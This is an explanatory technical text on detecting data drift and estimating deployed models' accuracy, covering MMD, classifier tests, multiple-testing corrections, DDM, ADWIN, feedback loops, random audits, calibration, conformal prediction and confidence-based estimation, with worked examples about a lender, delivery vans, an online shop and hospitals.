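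Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant σ sets how quickly that happens. If x and x′ are drawn from the old data and y and y′ from the new, then

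MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The applicants can be compared with a simpler kernel, which equals 1 if two people have the same combination of income and debt and 0 otherwise. Two old applicants match with probability 1/4, two new ones with probability 1/2, and an old and a new one with probability 1/4. MMD² is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/4. It would be zero if the two groups had the same distribution.

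To set the limit, a permutation test pools the old and new cases, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates MMD. After 999 random splits, the p-value is (1 + the number of splits with an MMD at least as large as the observed one)/1,000. MMD works on any type of data that has a suitable kernel, but the choice of kernel affects which shifts it detects. In Singh's experiment, MMD with default settings almost never detected a shift of up to 20 years in people's ages. One column may contribute little to the distance between whole rows, especially if other columns contain much larger numbers.

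The classifier two-sample test trains a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones. If this model is more accurate than guessing on cases held back from its training, the two sets differ. With 1,000 held-back cases, half of them old, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so 55% would be good evidence of drift. The test works on any data a classifier can take, and the features the classifier relies on most may help an engineer find the cause.

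Here too, a fixed limit can cause false alarms. Singh's version raises an alarm if the classifier's AUROC reaches 0.6. In DataEval's software tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data*, the AUROC reaches 0.61 on one batch of unaltered photographs.

| Method | Data it accepts | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | Categories, or numbers in bins | The share of cases in each bin | Changes within a bin or in how columns combine |
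| KS test | One column of ordered values | The shares at or below each value | Changes in how columns combine |
| MMD | Cases with a suitable kernel, often lists of numbers | Similarity within and between the two sets | Changes that barely affect the kernel |
| Classifier test | Anything a classifier can take | Success at distinguishing old from new | Changes that the classifier fails to learn |

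### Repeated tests and false alarms

A 5% limit allows one false alarm in 20 tests on average, and a monitor may run thousands of tests a year. If the lender tests 40 features a month, it should expect two false alarms each month. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value limit by the number of tests. With 40 features, a p-value must be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, to raise an alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a month to 5% or less. Because the lender repeats the tests every month, it must divide by 480 to keep the chance to 5% for a whole year, which gives a limit of about 0.0001.

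A stricter limit makes real changes harder to detect, though the effect can be small in a large batch. With 2,000 loans, the KS distance needed for an alarm rises from 0.03 for a single test to 0.043 for 40 tests and 0.05 for 480. With 50 loans, the distances are about 0.19, 0.27 and 0.31. An MMD test also needs enough shuffles to reach the stricter limit. With 999 shuffles, its minimum p-value is 0.001, so it could never raise an alarm under a limit of 0.0001.

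Seldon's guide also offers a false discovery rate correction, which limits the share of alarms that are false. The guide warns that Bonferroni becomes too strict when columns are related. Ten columns that always move together amount to one test, but Bonferroni still divides the limit by ten.

Singh claims that Bonferroni greatly reduces false alarms, but the tables in the preprint don't support this. The corrected and uncorrected results are identical at every batch size shown. The preprint gives the corrected limit as 0.007 for 14 features, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The KS test labelled uncorrected raised alarms on an average of 0 to 0.4 days in 30, while even a single test at the 5% level should average about 1.5. The software may have already corrected the results labelled uncorrected, since Singh lists Seldon's library among the tools. The preprint has one author and uses one dataset and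 five random seeds, so its exact alarm rates are weak evidence, but the batch-size problem follows from the formula for PSI.

### Why tests on pixels and words fail

Each of the van's camera images contains about 6.2 million numbers. Testing each number at the 5% significance level would produce about 311,000 false alarms, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each test to about 8 in a billion. That correction would be far too strict because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

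Even with unlimited data, these tests would be a poor guide to whether a change affects the detector. A slightly brighter camera setting changes almost every pixel but may not affect the detector. Doubling the number of cyclists could affect it a lot, but cyclists appear in different places, so the values of any one pixel hardly change.

Tests on word counts have a similar problem. They can't distinguish "Cancel my order but keep my subscription" from "Keep my order but cancel my subscription", which use the same words to make opposite requests. They would also raise an alarm if customers started to write "money back" instead of "refund", though this may make no difference to the shop's language model. Seldon's guide advises against testing raw text or tokens for this reason.

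The usual remedy is to test embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, produces to represent an image or text. Ideally, images or texts with similar content have similar embeddings even if their pixels or words differ. A monitor passes the old and new data through the same encoder and compares the two sets of embeddings using MMD or another test.

The DataEval tutorial does this with photographs of everyday objects. An encoder reduces each photograph, which may contain more than 600,000 numbers, to an embedding of 128 numbers. Four detectors, including MMD and a classifier test, find no drift between 5,717 training photographs and 5,823 others from the same collection. When random noise is added to the second set, all four detect drift. When only the last 60% of the photographs are noisy, the detectors also correctly locate where the change starts.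 But this is an easy test, because the classifier can separate the noisy set from the training set with an AUROC of 0.9986.

### How the encoder affects what a monitor detects

The test can detect only changes that the encoder captures. With an independent encoder, one trained for another purpose, the delivery company might get an alarm because its vans have entered a town with different house fronts, even though its detector finds pedestrians there just as well as before. An independent encoder stays the same when the company updates the detector.

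Embeddings from the detector's own inner layers better reflect the information it uses, but they can discard information that matters for the correct answer. For example, if the network represents a person on an electric scooter exactly like a pedestrian, a rise in scooters will look like a rise in pedestrians. An independent encoder might represent the two differently.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an influential early study, compared ways of detecting changes in several image datasets. In its experiments, statistical tests worked best when a trained classifier had first reduced the images to a few numbers. A model trained to distinguish old from new data also helped people describe a shift and judge whether it was harmful.

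Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared input and output monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. Their input monitor used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers. Their output monitor used a classifier's predictions for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They applied MMD to each and to the two combined.

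Kore and colleagues then deliberately changed the mix of patients. The combined monitor was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone, and the output monitor did nearly as well as the combination. Sensitivity depended heavily on the patient group. The combined monitor detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the new images, but it needed an extra 30% for patients over 65. They couldn't explain the difference.

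Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images in each set, the p-value fell below 0.05 only once an extra 40% of the new images came from men. With 500 images in each set, it never fell below 0.1. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for multiple tests, so in continuous use their method would need more images or larger changes to detect a shift.

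More recent evidence shows that a monitor can raise an alarm about a model's own embeddings when none of its outputs have changed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, studied chest X-ray classifiers that turn each image into an embedding h of 1,024 numbers. The last layer then computes the output scores

z = Wh + b

where W and b are fixed. If a change δ in the embedding satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so the scores stay the same. W has a rank of 11, which leaves 1,024 − 11 = 1,013 independent directions in which the embedding can move without affecting any output.

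Badea and colleagues moved the embeddings in this way in six tests. MMD on a 64-number summary of the embeddings raised an alarm in all six, while MMD on the outputs raised none. But the embedding monitor also raised no alarms when they chose changes that the summary leaves out.

These changes were artificial, but altered X-rays gave similar results. The researchers made 30 changes to the images, including blur, rotation and different brightness. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the embeddings, measured by squared length, had no effect on the five findings they studied. The embedding monitor raised alarms in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%.

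The output monitor was sometimes more sensitive than the embedding monitor. In six tests on two other networks, Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted the output scores. The output monitor detected the four largest shifts, while the embedding monitor missed all six. A component whose outputs matter therefore needs a direct check on them, even if it already has an embedding monitor.

Both medical studies used only chest X-rays, and Kore and colleagues call for tests on other kinds of data, including text. The online shop can compute embeddings of its customers' questions and the model's answers with its own encoder, without the vendor's help. But it would have to test on its own conversations whether changes in either set of embeddings are related to wrong answers.

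### Should a detector report harmless drift?

Kore and colleagues argue for monitoring changes in the data even when performance seems stable. Their main example is the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. The combined monitor detected the first wave, with some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly moved, so monitoring AUROC alone would have missed a change that was obvious to radiologists.

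The classifier kept working, but the alarm may still have been warranted. COVID-19 isn't among the classifier's 14 findings, so the AUROC couldn't show whether the hospital now needed a classifier for something else. Averages can also hide problems. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for some findings moved more.

Drift can also make a performance check misleading. In a case adapted from theirs, a hospital's model gives wrong results for 8% of men and 20% of women. When 90% of patients are men, the error rate is 9.2%. If the share of women rises to 90%, the error rate rises to 18.8%. A team that still checks 90 men and 10 women each month will keep getting about 9.2%, unless a drift alarm prompts it to change the sample.

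The case for fewer alarms is that engineers who constantly get needless ones may start to ignore them or turn them off, as Singh warns. In the supply-chain study that Solozobov cites, none of the drift alarms mattered. Du Pisanie and colleagues likewise object to requiring that a population stay exactly the same. They think a lender should ask whether the change is large enough to harm the predictions.

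Without labels, a rule that raises alarms only when performance is at risk has to rely on a substitute for measured performance, usually a change in the outputs, and this can fail. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a case in which two features of the applicants change, one raising the predicted risk and the other lowering it. The average prediction stays the same although the applicants are different, and the predictor may now be wrong about many of them.

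The best substitute also depends on the kind of harm. Badea and colleagues tried to predict how much each image change would worsen the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The change in average predicted probabilities worked best, with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that assumed the average harm seen with other kinds of change. Neither embedding measure was reliably better than the baseline. But for losses in AUROC, MMD on embeddings had an error 43% lower than the baseline's, while the change in average probabilities had an error 63% higher.

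This evidence is limited because the changes were simulated and both main classifiers had AUROCs below the minimum of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. It still shows that one label-free alarm cannot serve as a proxy for every kind of harm.

Much of the disagreement goes away if a drift alarm leads to an investigation rather than a repair. The DataEval tutorial recommends retraining when a detector finds drift, but retraining is a poor response to a corrupted data column and wastes effort if the component still works. For the vans, staff could label 200 random images from the period that triggered the alarm, which is enough to reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. This check takes little enough work to justify a fairly sensitive detector.

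The lender can't buy labels this way, so its early warnings are more valuable but harder to confirm. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which a new credit provider checks everyone's record for marketing. Every applicant then has one more credit enquiry on file, and a predictor that treats enquiries as a sign of risk gives them worse scores, although their risk hasn't changed. PSI on that column would show the jump within a month. An employee could trace the cause and correct the feature long before the first of those loans had a label.

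## Detecting a rise in errors when true outcomes arrive late

When true outcomes are available, a monitor can count a component's mistakes instead of inferring them from changed inputs. It can then detect a concept shift that label-free tests miss, such as the effect of the competitor's price cut on the shopping site. But it needs suitable labels and a rule for distinguishing a real rise in errors from random variation.

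### Turning right-or-wrong results into an alarm

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which processes one result at a time. After i results, DDM calculates the share of errors so far, p, and its standard error:

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

It stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. The system can then train a new model on the cases since the warning.

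Suppose the lender counts every default on a loan it granted as an error, and 5% of its first 2,000 loans default. DDM then declares drift when p + s reaches about 6.5%. If the default rate jumps to 8%, DDM needs roughly another 1,050 loans to detect the change. After a history of 20,000 loans, it would need 2,300, because p averages all results since the start and the old successes dilute the new errors.

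DDM can also raise alarms too easily early on. Software usually waits for 30 results before applying the rule, but a component with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of making no errors in those 30 cases. If it makes none, p_min and s_min are both zero, so the next error triggers an alarm.

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, discards old results once they no longer match the new ones. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than ε, ADWIN signals a change and drops the older results. The usual limit is

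ε = √(2σ² ln(2/δ′) / m) + 2 ln(2/δ′) / (3m)

where σ² is the variance of the results in the window, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and δ′ = δ / ln(n₀ + n₁). The operator chooses δ, which is roughly the chance of a false alarm at each step.

The table shows how many loans each method needs to detect a rise from 5% to 8%, with δ at 5% and defaults arriving at exactly the expected rate. A long history slows DDM but helps ADWIN, because it gives ADWIN a more precise old average to compare with.

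| Loans before the rise | Further loans needed by DDM | Further loans needed by ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| 20,000 | 2,300 | 940 |

DDM needs right-or-wrong results, while ADWIN accepts any number within a fixed range, such as the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Tracking this difference is useful because calibration can worsen while discrimination stays good. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which this happened over nine years to models that predicted acute kidney injury.

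### Checking constantly without accumulating false alarms

Repeated checks cause extra false alarms here too. Running a one-sided 5% test on accumulating results every week for ten weeks gives roughly a 17% chance of at least one false alarm, and further checks increase that chance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that a team can check after every label. It uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold together with a stated probability, however long the monitoring continues. The team first calculates an upper bound U on the error rate in labeled reference data. After each new label, it updates a lower bound L on the average error rate in use, and it raises an alarm when

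L > U + ε_tol

where ε_tol is the largest rise it will tolerate. If U is wrong with probability at most δ_S and any value of L is wrong with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This guarantee requires independent cases and an error measure with a fixed range, but it holds for any kind of shift.

The test therefore ignores harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it altered ones, allowing the error rate to rise by up to ten percentage points before the test should raise an alarm. Of the alterations they tried, only moving the digits within the image consistently triggered alarms, although a person would arguably find it the mildest.

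The test's guarantee makes it slow to detect small rises. In one simulation, U was about 2.5 points above the error rate measured on 1,000 reference cases, and the tolerance was five points. L therefore had to exceed the measured rate by about 7.5 points, so this setup would not detect a rise from 5% to 8%. For a related test, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is longer when the rise is smaller.

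*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes a later variant that supplements a few true labels with many labels from another model. Suppose the labeling model marks 6% of 1,500 unchecked answers as wrong. On 100 answers that people have also checked, the model marks 7% as wrong and people mark 9%. The estimated error rate is then 6% + (9% − 7%), or 8%. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the labeling model is poor, though a poor model does little to reduce the number of true labels needed.

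In the paper's experiments, the combined test raised an alarm only slightly earlier than the test with true labels alone. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabeled cases. In an experiment on a language model's answers, the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The test with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined test at about step 500. In a similar experiment on images, the test with true labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800 and the combined test at about step 760, while a label-free test raised none in the period. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

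*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no new labels. The researchers train a second model to predict the first model's errors, choose a threshold using old labeled data, and then track the share of new cases whose predicted error exceeds it. On four tabular datasets, even inaccurate error predictors found 40% to 90% of the high-error cases, and usually less than a quarter of the cases they flagged had low errors. However, the researchers created the shifts by removing groups from the training data and bringing them back later, which favors a method that looks for difficult groups.

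The method's false-alarm guarantee assumes that low-error cases above the threshold don't become more common in use. Even if this is true, the method can miss a rise in errors that occurs without a change in the inputs, as any label-free method can.

Methods that count errors directly avoid this blind spot only if their labels arrive promptly, represent all the cases the component handles and are unaffected by what people did with the prediction.

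### Labels that arrive too late

If the loan predictor starts to fail in March, the lender will make about 24,000 more loans before the first affected loans have final labels. ADWIN might then need only two more weeks of labels to detect the rise in errors, so a faster detector would barely shorten the total delay. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas can handle labels that arrive in late batches, but it would still be detecting errors in decisions made a year earlier.

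The labels that arrive first are misleading, because a default can occur in any month while a successful loan takes the full year to confirm. Suppose 100 of 2,000 loans (5%) will eventually default, 20 of them within three months. At three months, only those 20 loans have final labels, so the error rate appears to be 100%. Counting all the others as repaid gives 1%.

A fairer method compares each month's loans with earlier loans at the same age. If the yearly default rate rises from 5% to 8% and the three-month rate rises in proportion, from 1% to 1.6%, a one-sided 5% test on one month's 2,000 loans has about an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The lender gets this warning nine months before the final labels arrive. The comparison fails if the timing of defaults changes, for example because the lender lets new borrowers skip their first payments.

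### Labels for only some cases

The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the predictor starts to overstate the risk of self-employed people, the lender might refuse 400 good applicants a month, and none of these mistakes would appear in its data. The default rate among granted loans might even fall, as it would if the lender became stricter without any improvement in the predictor.

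Medicine has a similar problem, verification bias. Only some patients get the examination that settles whether they have a disease, and an earlier test result often influences which patients get it. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) relate this bias to their work on monitoring in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*.

More labels of the same kind don't help. The lender could instead grant loans to a random 2% of the applicants it would normally refuse. With 1,000 refusals a month, this gives 20 loans, each representing 50 applicants. The estimate would be rough, since one extra default among the 20 would raise the estimated default rate for all refused applicants by five percentage points. The lender would also have to accept the losses and still wait a year for these labels.

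### Outcomes that the prediction changes

A correct warning can look false if someone acts on it. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those 40 cases, so only 10 patients deteriorate. A monitor that compares warnings with outcomes counts 90 false alarms, although 30 of those patients would have deteriorated without treatment.

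The error count can even fall while the model gets worse. Suppose that a year later, only 24 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors trust the model less and treat a random half of the 100. Of the 24 at-risk patients, 12 get treatment and three of those deteriorate, as do all 12 who go untreated. The share of warnings that seem correct has risen from 10% to 15%, while the share that are actually correct has fallen from 40% to 24%.

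Feng and colleagues examine whether a hospital can monitor only the patients who got standard care, since no extra treatment altered their outcomes. These patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their overall error rate says little about everyone else. The researchers therefore compare outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. They show that this works under either of two conditions:

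- Among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The comparison can also take account of other recorded facts that influence the decision.
- Unrecorded facts may influence the decision, but the resulting gap between untreated patients and all patients stays constant. For example, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% might always deteriorate five percentage points less often than the whole group would without treatment.

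Their monitor uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In its simplest form, it adds up the differences between outcomes Y, coded as 0 or 1, and predicted risks p, and takes the largest sum over all possible starting points t′:

C(t) = max over t′ of |Σ (Y_i − p_i)|, summed from i = t′ to t

If ten patients each have a predicted risk of 20% and five deteriorate, the differences between their outcomes and predicted risks sum to 5 − 2 = 3. The method sets the alarm limit by repeatedly simulating outcomes for an unchanged model and finding a level that the monitored statistic, C, rarely exceeds.

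In simulations, the monitor took much longer to raise an alarm when doctors treated nearly every patient with a predicted risk above 50% and the model had become wrong mainly about high-risk patients. The cases that would have revealed the problem were then missing from the data. Continually retraining the model also delayed alarms, sometimes because retraining had corrected the problem.

Feng and colleagues also tried the monitor on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The alarm limit allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. Monitoring began in December 2019 and raised an alarm in late 2020, though the chart suggested that the change had started in May. The pandemic had altered the mix of patients, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the alarm alone couldn't show the cause.

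*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares the six procedures for hospital readmissions mentioned earlier with a naive monitor that ignores the effects of follow-up appointments. When doctors arrange follow-up for patients with high predicted risks, predictions of high risk look less accurate than they are, and predictions of low risk look more accurate. The naive monitor was the fastest in some simulations and among the slowest in others.

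Assigning follow-up at random, with known probabilities, removes this bias. A monitor can then give more weight to patients who got an option that was unlikely for them. But randomization sped up detection only when the risks had changed for patients with follow-up. It slowed detection when they had changed for patients without follow-up, because it moved patients out of that group. The most sensitive procedures checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup. One of these uses ordinary hospital records, but it assumes that they contain everything relevant to the doctors' decisions.

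### When a small random audit is the better choice

An audit takes a random sample of outputs and pays people to check them. To detect a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, it needs approximately

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

labels. The two constants correspond to a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 5% to 8%, n is about 380, or nearly ten weeks of work if the online shop's employees check 40 answers a week.

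| Rise in error rate | Labels needed | Weeks at 40 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 3,120 | 78 |
| 5% to 8% | 380 | 10 |
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 4 |
| 5% to 15% | 44 | just over 1 |

These figures assume that the shop already knows the 5% rate precisely. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 830 labels from each period. The shop also needs more labels if employees miss some errors. If they miss a fifth of them, a rise from 5% to 8% looks like one from 4% to 6.4%, and the shop needs about 485 labels, or 12 weeks, to detect it.

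DDM and ADWIN suit components whose labels arrive automatically and soon, such as a model that forecasts tomorrow's sales. An audit is better when each label costs money or when the free labels are unrepresentative. For example, the shop could count complaints, but customers who believe a wrong answer about their refund rights may never complain. An audit can't make the lender's outcomes arrive any sooner.

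Perception models and language models that write free text seldom get labels unless people add them by hand. The delivery company's 400 hand-labeled images a month are just enough to detect a rise from 5% to 8% in the share of images with a missed pedestrian. But the images must come from many trips, since hundreds of nearly identical frames from one street provide little more information than a single frame.

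A team that wants to act on paid labels as they come in can use a sequential test instead of waiting for the full sample. The shop might then detect a jump to 15% within a few weeks, but detecting a rise to 8% would usually take longer than the ten weeks a single planned test takes.

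## Using a predictor's confidence to estimate its accuracy

The lender waits a year for its labels, but its predictor gives every loan a probability of default on the first day. If those probabilities match the actual default rates, the lender can use them to estimate the predictor's accuracy before any outcomes arrive. This approach suits components with a fixed set of outputs, such as "default" and "repay", because each output then has a probability.

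### Calibration and how to measure it

If the predictor gives an applicant a 10% chance of default and predicts repayment, its confidence in that prediction is 0.9. A component is calibrated if, for every confidence s,

P(correct | confidence = s) = s

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts labeled outputs into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct outputs:

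ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b. Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs have a confidence of 0.9 and 85% of them are right, while the other 400 have a confidence of 0.6 and 65% of them are right. Each gap is five percentage points, so the ECE is five points. But the gaps have opposite signs and largely cancel when averaged, so the average confidence is 78% and the accuracy is 77%. If every later output had a confidence of 0.9, the average confidence would be five points too high.

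Sampling error also inflates ECE, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. If a perfectly calibrated model's outputs fall into ten equal bins, with an accuracy of about 80% in each, chance alone produces an ECE of about three percentage points with 1,000 outputs and about 0.3 points with 100,000. A lender that measures an ECE of three points on 1,000 old loans therefore has little reason to call its predictor miscalibrated.

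### Recalibration

Many models return scores that are too high or too low. Recalibration fits a curve from the score to the observed frequency, using labeled cases that the developers kept out of training. NannyML's *Estimating Model Performance without Ground Truth*, an article from a company that develops monitoring software, suggests passing the scores through a logistic regression. One common version is

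c(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × ln(s / (1 − s)) − b))

where the analyst chooses a and b to fit the labels. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Temperature scaling, the usual choice for neural networks, divides the network's raw class scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. For two classes this is the same curve with a = 1/T and b = 0.

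Recalibrating with a curve that always rises keeps the outputs in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. It can't fix a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones, but it can make a good ranking much more useful. The first section described a classifier that gave each correct output 0.99 and each wrong one 0.95. Recalibration would turn 0.99 into 1 and 0.95 into 0, and the average confidence would then match accuracy as it fell from 90% to 50%, as long as wrong outputs kept scoring 0.95. Recalibration can't improve a constant score equal to overall accuracy, whose average stays the same even when accuracy changes. Such a score is calibrated for the original mix of cases, but it lacks the discrimination that would let its average change with the mix.

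### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labeled cases for a different purpose. It replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes and guarantees how often the sets will contain the true one. For 90% coverage with 99 labeled calibration cases, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class.
2. Sort the 99 values and call the 90th smallest q. With n cases and a tolerated miss rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
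3. For a new case, include every class for which 1 minus the probability is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with probabilities of 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car gets the set "cyclist or pedestrian".

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. The new case's value then has the same chance of taking each of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger.

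The coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose the sets contain the true class for 95% of daytime images and 70% of night images. If 80% of the images are daytime, overall coverage meets the 90% guarantee, but coverage of night images is well below it. If night images become 80% of the total, the new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, and overall coverage falls to 75% even though the model handles each kind as well as before.

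A useless predictor can also have high coverage. If 5% of loans default, a set that always contains only "repay" covers 95% of loans and misses every default. Calibrating each class separately avoids this, but the lender then needs enough past defaults to set a threshold for that class.

Some prediction-set methods are designed for particular kinds of shift, including the one in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021). They still depend on an assumption about how the data changed that unlabeled data can't confirm. A monitor can detect without labels that the sets are growing, but it needs labels to count how often they leave out the correct answer.

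### From calibrated scores to estimated accuracy

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) starts from the fact that accuracy is an average. Give each output a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and the accuracy is the mean of those values. If the scores are calibrated on the new data, an output with a confidence of s has an expected value of s, so

estimated accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

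Suppose a predictor has a confidence of 0.9 on 60% of cases and 0.6 on the other 40%. Its estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. If the shares change to 30% and 70%, the estimate falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. Unlike a drift detector, CBPE can estimate how much accuracy falls when the inputs change, in this case by nine percentage points.

If concept shift then makes the component right on only 70% of the cases in the first group, true accuracy falls to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.63. The component still gives those cases a confidence of 0.9, so the estimate stays at 0.69.

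A confidence interval doesn't protect against this. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) derives intervals for the average-confidence estimate. If the cases are independent, the variance of the number of correct outputs is the sum of s(1 − s) over all outputs. For 1,000 cases in the 30/70 mix, that gives a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 66% to 72%, well above the true accuracy of 63%. The interval accounts for chance variation in which outputs are correct, but its calculation assumes that the confidence scores are calibrated.

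Accuracy is often the wrong measure for rare events, and CBPE can estimate others. It does this by filling in the expected confusion matrix, which counts correct and incorrect predictions for each class. Suppose the lender's predictor flags 200 of 2,000 new loans as risky, with an average default probability of 25%, and the other 1,800 loans have an average of 3%. The expected counts are:

| | Will default | Will repay |
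|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 1,746 |

The predictor should therefore catch 50 of 104 defaults, or 48%. Its estimated accuracy is 89.8%, lower than the 94.8% the lender would get by flagging nobody, so accuracy alone would be misleading. The estimates apply only to loans the lender grants.

### Why calibration can fail when only the inputs change

CBPE can go wrong even under pure covariate shift, because a calibration curve gives each score a single accuracy, averaged over everyone with that score. Suppose salaried and self-employed borrowers both get a confidence of 0.8, but the predictor is right for 90% of the salaried borrowers and 70% of the self-employed. With equal numbers of each, the score is calibrated. If P(Y|X) stays the same but 80% of new borrowers with this score are self-employed, only 74% of these predictions will be right, while CBPE will still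 estimate 80%.

Probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), which Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, tries to repair this by recalibrating for the new mix of inputs. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Call its estimated probability that an input is new h(x).
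2. Give each old case the weight w(x) = (n_old / n_new) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)), which estimates how much more common such inputs have become.
3. Fit the calibration curve to the old labels, using these weights.
4. Apply the curve to the new scores and proceed as in CBPE.

In the example, 500 of the 1,000 old borrowers and 200 of the 1,000 new ones are salaried, so h is 200/700 for salaried borrowers. Their weight is 0.4, and the weight for self-employed borrowers is 1.6. The weighted accuracy at a score of 0.8 is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.7, or 74%, which is correct.

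A developer could instead try to calibrate the scores within every group that might become more common, which is called multicalibration. Białek and colleagues consider this computationally demanding because the mix of groups can change in unlimited ways. PAPE only has to handle the change that has occurred. They also prove that for measures that average over single cases, such as accuracy, the estimate is off by at most the calibration error on the new data, but that error is unknown without new labels.

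The weights themselves can cause problems. Simple importance weighting, the covariate-shift method from the hospital example, uses the same kind of weights to average correctness over the old cases. If 990 of 1,000 old cases have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 50.5, those ten supply about half the total weight. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 39, so the 1,000 labels are worth about as much as 39 equally weighted ones. PAPE uses the weights only to fit a curve. A simple curve limits the influence of a few cases, but it can't supply outcomes for a kind of borrower the lender has never had.

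### Thresholds, differences and agreement

Other estimators don't need calibrated scores but rely on a different assumption. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), by Garg and colleagues, sets a threshold on old labeled data so that the share of outputs scoring below it equals the error rate. If 100 of 1,000 old outputs are wrong and exactly 100 score below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 180 of 1,000 new outputs score below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 82%. ATC assumes that the number of low-scoring outputs still matches the number of errors in new data, though the low-scoring outputs don't have to be the wrong ones.

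Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates accuracy on new data by subtracting the drop in average confidence from the original accuracy. A classifier with 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence is overconfident by five points. If its average confidence falls to 88% on new data, DoC estimates 83% accuracy, assuming the classifier is still overconfident by five points. A variant uses several labeled datasets to learn how much accuracy changes with each point of confidence, and assumes that the same rate applies to the next shift.

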